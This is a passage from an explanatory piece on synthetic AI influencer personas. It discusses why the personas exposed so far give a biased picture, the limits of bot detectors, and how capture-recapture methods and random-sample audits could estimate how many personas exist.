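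Exposure doesn't always lead to removal. After Silverman and Mantzarlis first reported on AI influencers with fake celebrity photos, Meta removed the accounts that had posted such photos but left many other unlabelled personas online. About two weeks later, Silverman and Mantzarlis sent Meta ten more accounts, including Foster's. Nine were still online when their article appeared.

It's hard to tell whether those ten had replaced the accounts Meta removed or had been there all along. The copies of Foster are clearer examples of replacement, and one on X was still posting more than seven months after Instagram removed the original. But a copy doesn't inherit the original's followers, so replacement is most useful to an operator who only needs many voices.

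### Personas nobody has found

These cases don't show what share of personas get caught, because nobody knows how many are still undetected. Suppose investigators have exposed 50 large personas and 50 small ones. If there are 100 large and 10,000 small personas in total, investigators have caught 50% of the large ones and 0.5% of the small ones, so prominence greatly increases the risk of detection. If there are 5,000 of each, they have caught 1% of both, and prominence makes no difference. The list of exposed personas would be the same in either case, so it can't show whether prominence matters.

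The known lifetimes of synthetic personas are misleading for the same reason. Personas that a platform deletes on their first day rarely make the news, which biases the average upward. The data also leave out personas that have gone unnoticed for years, and including them would raise the average.

Detectors have the same limitation, because researchers can train and test them only on fake accounts that somebody has already identified or that the researchers made themselves. Yang and Menczer thought fox8 was probably "the tip of the iceberg", since other operators might be more careful. A score of 0.989 on fox8 therefore shows how well software finds similar bots, but little about how well it finds the ones nobody has noticed.

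Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by checking how many from one catch turn up in a second, and the same method can estimate the total number of personas. If two teams independently find 100 personas each and ten appear on both lists, each team has probably found about a tenth of the total, so there are around 1,000. But this works only if the personas one team finds are no more or less likely than others to be found by the second team. Two teams that both search for shared scripts will find many of the same accounts and miss the same carefully run ones, so their estimate will be too low.

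A platform could get a better estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, whether or not they looked suspicious. If 1% of accounts were personas, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%. The checks would have to be much more reliable than today's detectors, since a 5% false alarm rate would count nearly 500 real people as personas. They would also intrude on thousands of ordinary users. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms run continuous detection with public audits, and an audit based on a random sample would at least give an estimate that doesn't depend on which personas happened to be caught.
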